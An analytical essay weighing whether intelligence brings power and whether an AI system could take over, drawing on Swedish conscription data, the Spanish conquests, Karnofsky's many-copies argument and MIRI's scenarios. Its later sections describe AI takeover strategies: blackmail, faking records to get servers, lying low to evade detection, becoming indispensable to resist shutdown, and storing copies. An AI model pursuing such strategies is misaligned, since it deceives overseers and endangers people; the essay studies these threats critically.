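The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel defined intelligence as the ability to achieve one's goals in many domains. Someone asked whether that made Donald Trump the most intelligent person in the world, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. Patel accepts the objection in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* (2026). If intelligence instead means skill with abstract ideas, Patel suspects that it correlates less with extreme power than height does.

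Sweden has unusually good data on this. For decades it called up nearly all young men for military service, mostly at 18, and gave them a written reasoning test that army experts regard as a good measure of general intelligence. Scores run from 1 to 9, and the middle fifth of men score 5. *Who Becomes a Politician?* (Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues, 2017) matched the scores of men born between 1951 and 1980 to records of everyone who stood for municipal or national office. The table uses six elections from 1991 to 2010. The last column assumes that scores follow a bell curve.

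| Group | Average score | Standard deviations above the population | Men who score lower than this average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 5.1 | – | 50% |
| Stood for a council but lost | 5.6 | 0.26 | 60% |
| Council members | 6.0 | 0.47 | 68% |
| Mayors | 6.4 | 0.68 | 75% |
| Members of parliament | 6.7 | 0.84 | 80% |

Intelligence helps in Swedish politics, since politicians' average score rises with every step up in rank. Family background explains only part of this, because elected politicians' lead over their own siblings was 70% as large as their lead over the population. But about one man in five scored higher than the average member of parliament, and very few of them became members. In a smaller sample that compares professions, members of parliament averaged 6.4, below lawyers and judges (6.8), economists (7.0) and doctors (7.4).

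Business leaders show a similar pattern. Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer (2018), in *Are CEOs born leaders?*, used the same military tests for 1.3 million men born between 1951 and 1978. About 26,000 of them ran a company at some point from 2004 to 2010. The military also measured the men's height, and psychologists interviewed them to judge qualities such as emotional stability, initiative and willingness to take responsibility. The median head of a large company, one with assets of at least $1.3 billion, ranked above

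- 83% of men in cognitive ability
- 92% in the qualities that the interviewers judged
- 74% in height
- 95% in a combination of all three.

Patel's guess about height doesn't hold for Swedish chief executives, although an extra centimetre raised the predicted chance of getting the job almost as much as an extra IQ point. The interview was the best predictor, with nearly twice the weight of the reasoning test.

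About 17% of the heads of large companies came from the top 4% in cognitive ability, so a man in that group was about four times as likely as the average man to become one, but his chances were still only about one in 2,000. The ratios that Adams and colleagues give imply that the sample contained about 145 heads of large companies, and roughly 25 of them came from the 52,000 men in the top 4%.

Science Norway reports that Knüpfer and his colleagues think many of the cleverest people may not want to run a large company because the money doesn't make up for the pressure and uncertainty. This can't be the whole explanation. The study also found about 18,000 men already pursuing careers in management who had a better combination of traits than the median head of a large company. That is more than 100 times the number of top jobs, so most of these men would have failed to get one however much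 they wanted it.

Patel attributes power mainly to having the authority and trust to get many people to cooperate. A president is powerful because hundreds of millions of people accept the government as legitimate. By contrast, Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died poor and lies in an unmarked grave.

### From small gaps to large ones

These findings count against the idea that whoever reasons best ends up in charge, but they are much weaker evidence about a superintelligence. The army's reasoning test covered inductive reasoning, synonyms, spatial puzzles and technical comprehension. It didn't test whether a recruit could sense a group's mood or persuade a committee. Yudkowsky and Soares complain on If Anyone Builds It that films portray very intelligent characters as nerds who are bad at romance. By Bostrom's definition, a superintelligence would be better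 than people at politics as well as at the skills the army tested, so it would have the social skills that Trevithick may have lacked and that the interviewers seem to have partly measured.

The gaps in the Swedish data are also small, and chess shows that small gaps can be a misleading guide to large ones. A player with a lead of 100 rating points scores about 64%, so someone who had only watched such matches might conclude that skill is one modest influence among many. A player with a lead of 2,400 rating points drops the equivalent of about one game in a million. Chess players can calculate the second figure using the Elo formula, but nobody has a formula that turns a gap in intelligence into a chance of gaining power.

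Critics reply that the range of human ability is already wide, so differences between people should already show what intelligence can do. AI Impacts points out that computers reached amateur level at chess in the 1950s but didn't beat the world champion until 1997. According to Vinding, computers became about a million times more powerful over that period.

But much of that distance comes from practice. A novice and a grandmaster may have had similar talent as children, and a reasoning test at 18 poorly predicts the skill a politician gains in 30 years of meetings. Vinding also cites an estimate that perfect chess would earn a rating of about 3600, only roughly 700 points above Carlsen's peak. The best engines have since passed that rating.

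A more serious objection is Cegłowski's point that a genius working alone can't do much. AI Impacts notes that the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, took about 100,000 people several years. It took that long even though John von Neumann, one of the cleverest scientists who ever lived, worked on it. Someone twice as clever as everyone else would own a larger share of the technology that everybody can buy, not technology that is twice as good. Patel therefore expects automated companies to outcompete human ones in the ordinary way, rather than a single AI to outthink everyone.

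One of Patel's readers replied, as MIRI did to Cegłowski, that many copies of an AI could work at once. The copies might also combine a physicist's knowledge with a politician's feel for people, a rare combination in one person, and they could all share the same goal. If so, the relevant evidence is about groups. Patel cites the economist Garett Jones, who finds that IQ correlates only modestly with income among individuals but strongly with success among nations. That might mean intelligence brings more power to groups than to their members. But test scores may also be higher in rich countries because they feed and teach their children better, so the correlation alone doesn't show how much of the success intelligence caused.

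### Five hundred men in Mexico

The small forces that conquered large parts of the Americas and the Indian Ocean coast in the early 1500s seem closer to what people fear from an AI. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, describes three of them in AI Impacts' *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*. Hernán Cortés overthrew the Aztec empire, Francisco Pizarro seized the Inca empire after arriving with 168 soldiers, and Afonso de Albuquerque captured strategic ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal, usually with about a thousand European soldiers. Kokotajlo concludes that, in mildly favourable circumstances, a small AI might take over the world without godlike technology.

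The essay gives these numbers for Cortés:

| When | Cortés's side | The other side |
|---|---|---|
| April 1519 | About 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannon | An empire of several million people, with over 200,000 in the capital |
| 1520 | Part of that force, after he left 200 men in the capital | A Spanish force twice the size of his own, with orders to arrest him |
| May 1521 | About 1,000 Spaniards, 80,000 to 200,000 local allies, 16 cannon and 13 boats | 80,000 to 300,000 warriors and 400 boats |

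Cortés entered the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, as a guest and took the emperor hostage. He then marched to the coast, defeated the Spaniards who had come to arrest him and added the survivors to his army. When he got back, the city was rebelling. His men killed the emperor and fought their way out with heavy losses. They took shelter in Tlaxcala, a city already considering a revolt against the Aztecs, and returned the next year to take the capital.

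The last row of the table shows how much Cortés's allies changed the odds. If the original 500 men had faced the defenders of 1521 without allies, they would have been outnumbered by between 160 and 600 to one. With the allies, the ratio ranged from nearly four to one against Cortés to about five to two in his favour. Spaniards made up roughly 1% of the army that won, so by then the war was between two large Mesoamerican armies, one of which had Spanish help.

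Spanish technology was better, but not overwhelmingly. Kokotajlo, in *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, says the Spaniards' guns took two minutes to reload, so they mostly fought with swords. Many Spaniards swapped their steel armour for Aztec cloth armour, which was more comfortable and almost as good. They were nearly wiped out several times. Still, steel, horses and cannon won them early fights against larger forces, and without those victories few cities would have wanted them as allies.

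Kokotajlo asks what would have happened if Cortés had given all his equipment to 500 local warriors, trained them to use it and gone home. He doubts that they would have conquered Mexico, so he infers that the Spaniards also had better strategy and diplomacy. He attributes this to experience. Spain had already conquered the Canary Islands, the Portuguese had spent more than a century capturing ports and building forts around Africa, and Pizarro could copy Cortés. But the thought experiment is not clear evidence of greater skill, because 500 warriors from one city would have had that city's enemies, while the Spaniards arrived with no local feuds and could negotiate with anyone.

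Disease is the most disputed factor. A commenter on the essay argued that historians see smallpox and other European diseases as the main cause of these conquests, with technology and strategy far behind. In Peru, smallpox killed the emperor before Pizarro arrived, and two of his sons then fought a civil war over the throne. Europeans failed to conquer most of Africa until the late nineteenth century, which the commenter attributed to Africans' immunity to the same diseases. Kokotajlo at first limited his conclusion to times of chaos and disruption, but dropped that limit after reading three long histories.

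His best evidence is Afonso, who had no plague to help him and faced enemies with plenty of gunpowder. But Afonso wanted only ports, a much smaller goal than an empire. In Mexico, smallpox killed people on both sides, so it doesn't by itself explain why one native army beat the other. But it did particular harm to the Aztecs, whose chain of command was in ruins when Cortés returned, according to an account the commenter quotes. It seems unwise to be confident that Cortés would have won the siege without smallpox.

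### Who conquered whom?

More fundamentally, historians object that stories like this treat the local people as a single group waiting to be conquered. A commenter on Kokotajlo's talk cites Matthew Restall's *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* on the region's many hostile peoples, who looked for allies against each other and especially against the strongest local power. Tlaxcala saw a thousand foreigners with cannon as useful allies in its own war. The Spaniards later broke their treaties and claimed the whole region, but for years they still ruled through local nobles and existing systems of tribute, and they treated the Tlaxcalans better than others.

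The sources are also a problem. Gardiner warns in *The Aztec Empire* that Spanish accounts presented the conquest as a just war and the native people as childlike. Writers with those motives would tend to describe the Spanish as cunning and their victims as naive. This weakens the case for superior Spanish strategy more than the case for allies, because a Spaniard who wanted the glory had little reason to exaggerate how much others helped.

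Kokotajlo's talk accepts much of this. It describes military takeover as "a diplomatic process in which you convince people to obey you". A conqueror doesn't have to be stronger than everyone at once, because each victory can bring in allies for the next. Suppose that each victory makes a force half as large again:

size after n victories = 500 × 1.5^n

The force passes 100,000 after 14 victories. If it has a 90% chance of surviving each battle, it gets that far only 23% of the time, but at 99% it does so 87% of the time. A modest edge in each battle can therefore decide who ends up with an empire. The real campaign was less regular, since whole cities changed sides together, but the model shows why the number of soldiers at the start is a poor guide to the outcome. The Spaniards defeated empires about 10,000 times their size, though Kokotajlo says that from a list of their assets, he would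 have expected them to beat a force ten times their size.

The model also shows why many such attempts should fail early. The AI Impacts essay denies that the conquistadors failed many times for each success. In the later talk, Kokotajlo estimates that six to twelve other parties wandered around the Americas, found little and died of starvation or something similar. Most never met an empire they could have conquered, so they don't give us a failure rate. But anyone who studies only Cortés and Pizarro will overestimate a small force's chances.

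These conquests are good evidence that a side with almost no soldiers can win. They give some support to the weak claim, because an AI that could recruit people might overcome a huge disadvantage in numbers. The essay describes a hypothetical war between two groups of people, one of which takes advice from AI systems. That group wins, and its AI advisers gradually become the real rulers.

The conquests of Mexico and Peru can't show that intelligence brings power, because there is no reason to think that the Spaniards were more intelligent than the people they conquered, and Pizarro couldn't read. The Spaniards had better weapons, more experience of conquest and immunity to smallpox. The essay concedes that no AI would have experience of taking over the world, but suggests that "perhaps an intelligence advantage would give it the same benefits". That may be right, but the conquests don't test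 it. Experience might also favour people over an AI, because those guarding it can read about past conquests. When Pizarro invited the Inca emperor to a meeting and kidnapped him, he was repeating a trick that had worked in Mexico, but the emperor had no such example to learn from.

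## Would an AI system start at a disadvantage?

In each comparison, the side that stands for the AI starts out weak: Cortés landed in Mexico with 500 men, the prisoner wakes up in a cell, and Leela begins without its queen. Premise 3 of the argument for catastrophe includes the same assumption as a concession to critics, but an AI may start out stronger than that.

### The position at the end of 2026

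An AI system's most obvious disadvantage is that it has no body. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, expects even much more capable systems to exist only on computers, though they could use those computers to operate robots and laboratory equipment. For now, an AI could do only a limited amount with general-purpose robots. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), an episode of Dwarkesh Patel's podcast from late November, the Google DeepMind researcher Ege Erdil forecast that by next year AI would control robots well enough to do simple jobs, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed. Jobs such as repairing a power line in a storm are much harder.

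People therefore have to keep the computers running. They operate the power stations, mine the metals and make the chips. An AI that got rid of people today would soon run out of electricity. Forecasters disagree about how long AI will depend on human workers. In Bankless' *AI DEBATE* (2025), Daniel Kokotajlo estimated that superintelligent systems could build a fully automated economy in about a year. He started from the time the United States took to switch its car factories to aircraft in the Second World War, and guessed that AI could manage a similar change three to five times faster. He also assumed that governments would cut regulations for fear of losing a race. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. The middle claim, about the disadvantages a real system is likely to have, looks much stronger if an AI needs human workers for one year than if it needs them for more than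 a decade.

The companies that run AI systems can switch off only the copies they hold. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, told Patel that the leading laboratories' security is too weak. In *Paul Christiano* (2026), he says there is a good chance that a very powerful system would leak or be stolen if its developers tried to hold it back. A thief could switch off the stolen copy, but the developer could no longer shut down every copy on its own.

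Developers can also record what their systems do, although Christiano doubts that their methods are mature enough to notice when things start to go wrong. They can't count on ordinary network security to contain a system. In the tests behind the AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke into a simulated company network every time. Its safeguards were off and no security team was watching, and Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that a setup error gave it a head start.

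An AI's owners could delete it after a single detected failure. So far, though, the consequences of such failures have been mild, and people have kept using AI. Jake Steckler, who used to command a US military company with attack helicopters, is sceptical about AI takeover, but he acknowledges in *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios* (2026) that AI agents have escaped from closed test environments, hacked companies and probed government websites.

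The comparison with a prisoner also fails because an AI system helps to build its own prison. According to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, Christiano's main short-term worry is that AI development is increasingly automated, which rapidly increases the amount and quality of work that goes into the next system.

### Who decides how much power an AI gets?

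In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor deny that more capable AI automatically becomes more powerful. The blogger dkalish, in *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, describes their diagram contrasting two accounts of how people could lose control. In the account they reject, greater capability leads more or less inevitably to greater power, and people can only try to control the powerful systems that result. In their own account, people decide what a system may do, so safety depends mostly on institutions, incentives and regulation. On this view, society can choose to keep an AI at a structural disadvantage. For example, a program that can devise excellent trades has no money to make them with until someone opens an account for it.

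Narayanan expects the effects of AI to spread slowly. In the Bankless debate with Kokotajlo, he described four stages. Developers first invent a capability and then build it into products. Users have to learn to fit those products into their work. Finally, business models, laws and norms have to change, which takes longest. He thought the world would come to look very different over decades.

Narayanan also disputed the idea of superintelligence. People are limited at chess by how much they can calculate, so a machine can become dramatically better than they are. He thinks most tasks are more like writing, where people disagree about what counts as good and a writer can use only what somebody has already found out. More computing doesn't help much with either problem, and new knowledge often requires experiments in the real world. He also thinks there is a limit to how persuasive a text can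 be. The persuasion experiments partly support him, since AI lost its lead over coached debaters once it had to write at about their speed and length.

Kokotajlo replied that superintelligence, as he defines it, only has to beat the best humans at every cognitive task that matters, even if a limit on possible performance keeps some of its leads small. Narayanan then asked why slightly better minds would transform the economy, when nobody would expect that from slightly better people. Kokotajlo answered that in many fields the best people finish a job in a quarter of the time a typical professional needs, and that it would be a strange coincidence if the fastest person so far were already at the limit. This argument is reasonable for designing rockets, but weaker for jobs where even the best people spend most of their time waiting for an organism to grow or a material to cure.

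*AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that Narayanan and Kapoor move too quickly from the claim that impacts arrive gradually to the conclusion that AI resembles earlier technologies. The objection is fair, because Narayanan's four stages explain how firms adopt a tool they want to use, but a program can break into a bank that hasn't adopted it.

Another problem with their view is that no single body decides how much access AI systems get. Thousands of companies decide separately, and each can profit from giving its own systems more freedom while everybody shares the risk. dkalish expects the profit motive and the race between the United States and China to help AI overcome obstacles faster. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer with regulation, and if it works, a very capable system could remain weak for a long time. But that is a forecast about politics, and it gives no reason to think that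 people would beat a system they had already given broad access.

### Three hundred million ordinary minds

Holden Karnofsky, a grant-maker who had spent much of his career on helping people in poor countries, argued in 2022 that AI could win without being superintelligent. In Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, he relies on numbers instead. Training a model takes far more computing than running one copy of it. Karnofsky assumed that in about 2036 somebody would train a system able to do any job that a person can do remotely from a computer. Whoever trained it could then use the same computers to run copies:

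copies running for a year = operations used in training / (operations per second for one copy × 31.5 million seconds)

With estimates from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, Karnofsky got several hundred million copies. Round numbers that give such a result are 10^30 operations for training and 10^14 a second for each copy, which come to 317 million. That is about 150 times the size of the US armed forces and, by Karnofsky's reckoning, somewhere between 5% and 10% of the world's working-age population. But the result depends heavily on the size of the training run:

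| Operations used in training | Copies running for a year |
|---|---|
| 10^30 | 317 million |
| 10^28 | 3.2 million |
| 10^26 | 32,000 |

The table keeps the cost of running a copy fixed. If copies became ten times cheaper to run, every figure would be ten times higher. A system that arrived well before 2036 would probably have fewer copies, because fewer chips would exist by then. This is consistent with Amodei's forecast that developers will be able to run millions of copies on the computers they have by about 2027. But he expects each copy to work at 10 to 100 times human speed. Three million copies at 100 times human speed would do as much thinking in a year as 300 million at human speed, so Karnofsky's population might in effect arrive nine years early. Amodei adds that the copies may often have to wait for things to happen in the physical world.

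If Karnofsky is right, handicapped chess is a misleading analogy, because the AI would start with an advantage in numbers. His conclusion assumes that the copies all want to overthrow humanity and coordinate to do it. He made this assumption openly so that he could ask only whether they could succeed. If just 1% of the 317 million copies took part, they would still outnumber American troops, but the copies that hadn't joined would outnumber them 99 to 1.

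Karnofsky admits that the copies would run on other people's computers. If their plan became obvious, people could attack or shut down the few places where most of the servers are. The AIs would therefore need a headquarters, meaning property where they could run servers safely. To get one, they might promise rewards to people who rented it for them, blackmail an executive, or fake a company's records so that its servers appeared to be doing profitable work. They could then grow from 317 million copies to five billion in only four doublings, but that would require either 16 times as many computers, which people would have to make and sell, or programs that need a sixteenth of the computing. The AIs could work on making the programs more efficient without buying anything, which would be much harder to notice.

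Karnofsky asks readers who doubt that anything without a body could be dangerous to imagine a huge population of skilled humans on another planet who attack civilisation using only the internet. People on Earth would be right to worry. But the other planet has its own farms and power stations, and nobody on Earth can switch it off. The comparison answers the objection about bodies by leaving out the disadvantage of depending on humans.

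Erdil and Kokotajlo had no major dispute about how many AIs there would be when they met on Patel's podcast. Patel had expected a debate but found that they agreed on a lot. Erdil put the chance of an intelligence explosion producing AI better than any human expert before 2029 at around 20%, while Kokotajlo put it above 50%. In his summary, Patel mentions one other important disagreement, which concerns what the AIs would want and so how well people should expect to be treated once AIs far exceed humanity in population and cognitive power.

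### Preparing for a conflict

MIRI expects a superintelligence to get rid of its disadvantages before any open conflict. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) sets a lower limit on what such a system could do by imagining a small nation of brilliant scientists who work around the clock and think at 10,000 times human speed. They would do almost two centuries of thinking every week. MIRI expects them to win for the same reason that a modern army would beat one from the eleventh century.

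But much of research is waiting, as MIRI acknowledges. A car that was 100 times faster wouldn't make shopping for groceries 100 times faster. If w is the share of a project that people spend waiting for experiments and construction, and s is how many times faster the AI thinks, then

speed-up = 1 / (w + (1 − w) / s)

An AI working at 10,000 times human speed would finish a project that was 10% waiting only about ten times faster than humans would, so a 20-year weapons programme would still take two years. If the AI also found ways to avoid nine-tenths of the waiting, as MIRI thinks it would, the programme would take under 11 weeks. It could plan like the designers of space probes, who run cheap simulations because real tests are slow and expensive. It might also prefer very small machines or engineered microbes, which can carry out experiments and attacks much faster than anything of human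 size.

Some of this preparation might leave few traces outside a data centre. Erdil describes a feedback loop in which better AIs use a fixed pool of computers with increasing efficiency to improve AI, until they make perhaps ten years of progress in six months. He thinks this is only 10–20% likely over the next three years. Anyone watching for large chip purchases would see nothing unusual if it happened. According to Patel, Christiano argues that even a system trained entirely inside a data centre could leave humans with very little chance of competing with it.

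Steckler thinks people who tell such stories underestimate how hard it is to defeat an army. As a commander, he was responsible for about $400 million of helicopters, drones, vehicles and guns, and he says a swarm of AI agents that controlled the entire internet and power grid could have disabled almost none of it. The US military has over two million troops and about 750 bases abroad. People operate nearly all its equipment, and most of it isn't connected to the internet. Even the drones that use AI need crews to launch them. Steckler doesn't expect the military to change quickly, since some American cavalry units still rode horses in the 1940s and the nuclear command system used 8-inch floppy disks until 2019.

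Steckler sees three ways for an AI to overcome this disadvantage. It could take over existing weapons, build its own, or use threats and persuasion to make armies stand down. Each requires a series of unlikely events, and he argues that the improbabilities compound. MIRI instead stresses that an AI could try many approaches at once and "only one of them needs to work".

Both sides are right about the arithmetic. Suppose each of Steckler's three routes has five steps, and all the steps are independent. If the AI has a 50% chance at each step, each route has a 3% chance of working, and the chance that at least one works is 9%. If it has an 80% chance at each step, those figures rise to 33% and 70%. The result depends mainly on how good the AI is at each step, which is what the two sides disagree about. MIRI's point also assumes that a failure on one route doesn't expose the others. If people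 discovered a secret weapons factory, they would start looking for other preparations too.

Steckler's facts about tanks and helicopters are good evidence against a takeover by hacking weapons. They matter less if the AI uses engineered microbes, as MIRI describes, because an army's weapons can't stop a disease. But the AI would then need a laboratory and either capable robots or people willing to do the work, whether or not they knew its purpose.

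### If people catch it early

In titotal's example, people discover a hostile AI while it still relies on them for electricity and servers, and every military turns against it. titotal remarks that it is hard to outthink a missile flying towards your server farm at 800 km/h. One reader replied that people wouldn't discover the AI in time, because spotting deception is a contest of intelligence and a hostile AI "isn't going to politely announce itself at its weakest position". On this view, people would learn of the conflict only after the AI had made sure of winning.

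An AI has to stay hidden at every step, because people need to notice it only once. If they have a 1% chance of noticing each risky act, the AI gets through 50 acts unnoticed about 61% of the time. If the chance is 5%, that falls to less than 8%. Setting up a headquarters of the kind Karnofsky describes could easily take 50 such acts, since the AI would have to move money, rent buildings and recruit people who might talk.

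Those figures probably overstate the danger to the AI. A trick that gets past the monitoring software once may work every time, so the risks aren't independent. More importantly, an AI that does good work and waits isn't taking any risky actions. MIRI points out that even fairly unintelligent people can lie low and behave well until they get an opportunity. While the AI waits, its owners may give it more access of their own accord, but they may also replace it with a newer system that has different goals.

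The reader also assumes that the AI is already superintelligent when it first needs to hide. If AI improves in steps, the first system with a reason to hide may be bad at it, and people have already caught some of today's agents doing things they shouldn't. The reader added that an AI discovered on a laboratory's servers has "probably already escaped". That might sometimes be true, but if it is the answer to every case, no discovery could count as early. The claim that a superintelligence will have foreseen every plan has the same fault.

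titotal's example has a gap as well, because discovering a threat doesn't guarantee that anyone will act on it. One careful company might stop, MIRI argues, while less careful ones carried on. Karnofsky thinks the AIs' headquarters might look merely suspicious, and that governments might hesitate to attack it, as they hesitate to attack many small countries today. He also expected scattered incidents in which AI systems caused trouble without the world giving up on AI, and the incidents that Steckler lists fit that forecast.

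An AI may not need to hide. MIRI expects a superintelligence to make itself "indispensable or undetectable", and being indispensable would protect it even from people who knew it was dangerous. If hospitals, banks and power companies couldn't work without it, switching it off would hurt millions of people immediately, while the harm from leaving it on would be uncertain and in the future. MIRI thinks governments could still keep critical infrastructure from depending on AI, but may not be able to for much longer.

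### Checkpoints

Some critics expect people to have several opportunities to stop a dangerous AI. The psychologist Steven Pinker's advice about an all-powerful, tamper-proof doomsday computer was "don't build one". Blake Richards and colleagues argued in 2023 that a superintelligence would try to preserve humanity, because it would need people as much as people need the plants that make oxygen. In 2016 Eric Schmidt, then a senior Google executive, asked whether people wouldn't notice and turn the computers off. He has since become more worried about AI, mainly its malicious use.

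Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, turn these remarks into a formal argument. Before a superintelligence could threaten humanity, people would have to pass several checkpoints:

1. They build it.
2. They give up control of the resources it needs.
3. They develop a fully automated economy.
4. They give it access to weapons of mass destruction.
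5. They fail to shut it down when it becomes a threat.

The argument is that people can prevent the catastrophe because they could intervene at each checkpoint. Swoboda and colleagues find only the first checkpoint promising. They think the case for the others depends on underestimating what a superintelligence could do.

They argue that a superintelligence would probably find ways to acquire the resources it needs without human assistance. It could make money by trading, impersonate people, or exploit software flaws that nobody else knew about. But these methods yield money and access to computers, and people would still have to make the chips and run the power stations, though without knowing whom they were working for. They could take advantage of the AI's dependence as soon as they found out, so this checkpoint depends on how well they can detect the AI. Richards and colleagues' point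 about oxygen is weaker, because one group can need another without obeying it, as farmers need their cows.

Swoboda and colleagues expect a superintelligence to reach weapons by hacking, even if nobody gives it access. Steckler's point that the equipment is offline and needs a crew is a good reply for most weapons.

They are just as doubtful that people could shut a superintelligence down. It could store copies of itself in many places, threaten to cause damage if anyone tried to switch it off, or become so much a part of power grids and financial networks that a shutdown would disrupt society. To store copies, it would have to escape and have somewhere to run them, and each copy would be one more for people to find. It could become part of the power grid without doing either, because customers would install it themselves. Integration into infrastructure is therefore their strongest reason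 for doubting shutdown, since it depends least on superhuman cunning.

Elsewhere, Swoboda and colleagues rely heavily on Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, inferring from it that a superintelligent system would probably get the resources it wanted and prepare for a shutdown in advance. The definition implies that the system would choose its methods well, but not that those methods would work if it started from a weak position.

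The first checkpoint also has problems, because people would have to recognise that they were about to build something dangerous and then agree not to build it. New abilities often appear in AI models without warning, and attempts to explain a model's inner workings can produce plausible but misleading answers. On agreement, Swoboda and colleagues point to the 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause in AI development, but no leading laboratory joined.

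Christiano now wants the laboratories to pause work on better algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft. Erdil thinks it is too early for a pause. In November 2026 Christiano estimated about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if development doesn't slow down. By that estimate, the most promising checkpoint could be gone before the end of 2027.
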